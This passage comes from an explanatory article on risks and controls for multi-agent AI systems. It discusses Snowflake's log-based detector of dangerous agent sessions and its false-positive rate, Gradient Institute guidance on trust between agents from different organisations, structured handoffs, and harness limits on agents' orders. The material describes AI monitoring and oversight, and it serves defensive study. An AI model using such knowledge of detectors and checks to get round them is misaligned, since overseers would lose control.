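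This is useful evidence that structured inputs and precise instructions can make answers more consistent. But at 95%, a network that handles 1,000 questions a day would give about 50 wrong answers. That may be tolerable for questions about hand luggage if customers can check the policy, but much less so if the agent can issue refunds.

*Beyond the Prompt*, from the data software company Snowflake, gives a count from a company's internal use of agents. Snowflake is developing a detector that reconstructs what an agent did from its log. Code puts the events into a common format and checks for sensitive data, and models help judge whether the sequence looks dangerous. If a model returns a malformed verdict, the system records a failure instead of treating the session as harmless.

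Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged before letting it block anything. Of these, 561 (92%) were authorised engineering and security work, 21 were confirmed as real detections, and 28 were left unresolved. If every flag had stopped a session, the detector would have interrupted about 27 legitimate sessions for each confirmed detection. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it didn't measure how many dangerous sessions the detector missed.

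To judge a harness in real use, one would want to know how many actions the agents proposed, how many the code blocked, how many of the blocked actions were valid, what harm got through and how much overhead the checks added. Cognizant measured answers rather than blocked actions, and Snowflake's detector relies partly on models' judgement. Field data on deterministic checks in teams of agents is still scarce, which is unsurprising given how few organisations deliberately connect their agents.

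### What if no one controls the shared record?

The workshop can inspect its own record and change its own rules, but not Hill Steel's. If the supplier also has an agent, the two companies may exchange quotes and orders without a record they both trust.

The Gradient Institute had argued in an earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), that organisations have to assess the whole system because some failures don't belong to any single agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* extends the analysis to agents from different organisations and distinguishes three settings:

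| Setting | Who governs the agents | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | That organisation governs all of them | All the agents come from the same source |
| Several organisations with agreed rules | Each governs its own agents under a common framework | The framework and shared infrastructure |
| Open environment | No central authority | Verification of each interaction, or none |

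The guidance lists possible controls without prescribing any, because the right choice depends on how likely and how serious a failure would be. It advises organisations to consider whether a task needs an autonomous agent. It rates structured handoffs among the most valuable technical measures for agents that exchange work.

In one example, a contractor on a short-term job asks the company's chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. If the chatbot passes the request on in plain text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class fare from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form, the booking agent sees that the airport and cabin class fields are empty and asks about them.

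The institute cites Cemri and colleagues to show how common such failures are. Cemri and colleagues doubted that standard message formats would prevent these failures, but this is compatible with the institute's position, because a form helps only with the questions its designer foresaw. The guidance also suggests logging what each agent inferred from a message, so that people can later trace where a wrong assumption began.

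Within one organisation, a single owner can apply all of these controls. When several organisations agree on rules, a marketplace or other intermediary could hold the shared record and enforce the rules that depend on it. The workshop would rely on that intermediary to keep accurate records and apply the rules fairly. In an open environment there may be no such owner, and the institute starts from distrust and has each organisation contain and verify every interaction.

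Even there, the workshop's harness can control what the workshop does. It can block orders above the budget, require an unexpired quote and limit what the workshop's agents disclose. It can't make Hill Steel's stock figures accurate or stop the supplier from selling the same brackets to someone else before the order arrives. For that, the workshop needs a commitment from the supplier, such as a reservation with an expiry time and a penalty for breaking it.

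A company may also enter an open environment unintentionally. The institute warns that a system designed for human customers changes when customers send their own agents instead. A person may ask for one quote and wait, while an agent could ask for hundreds and act on each reply immediately. The workshop would be safer if it applied the same limits and checks to every request, whether from a person or a program.
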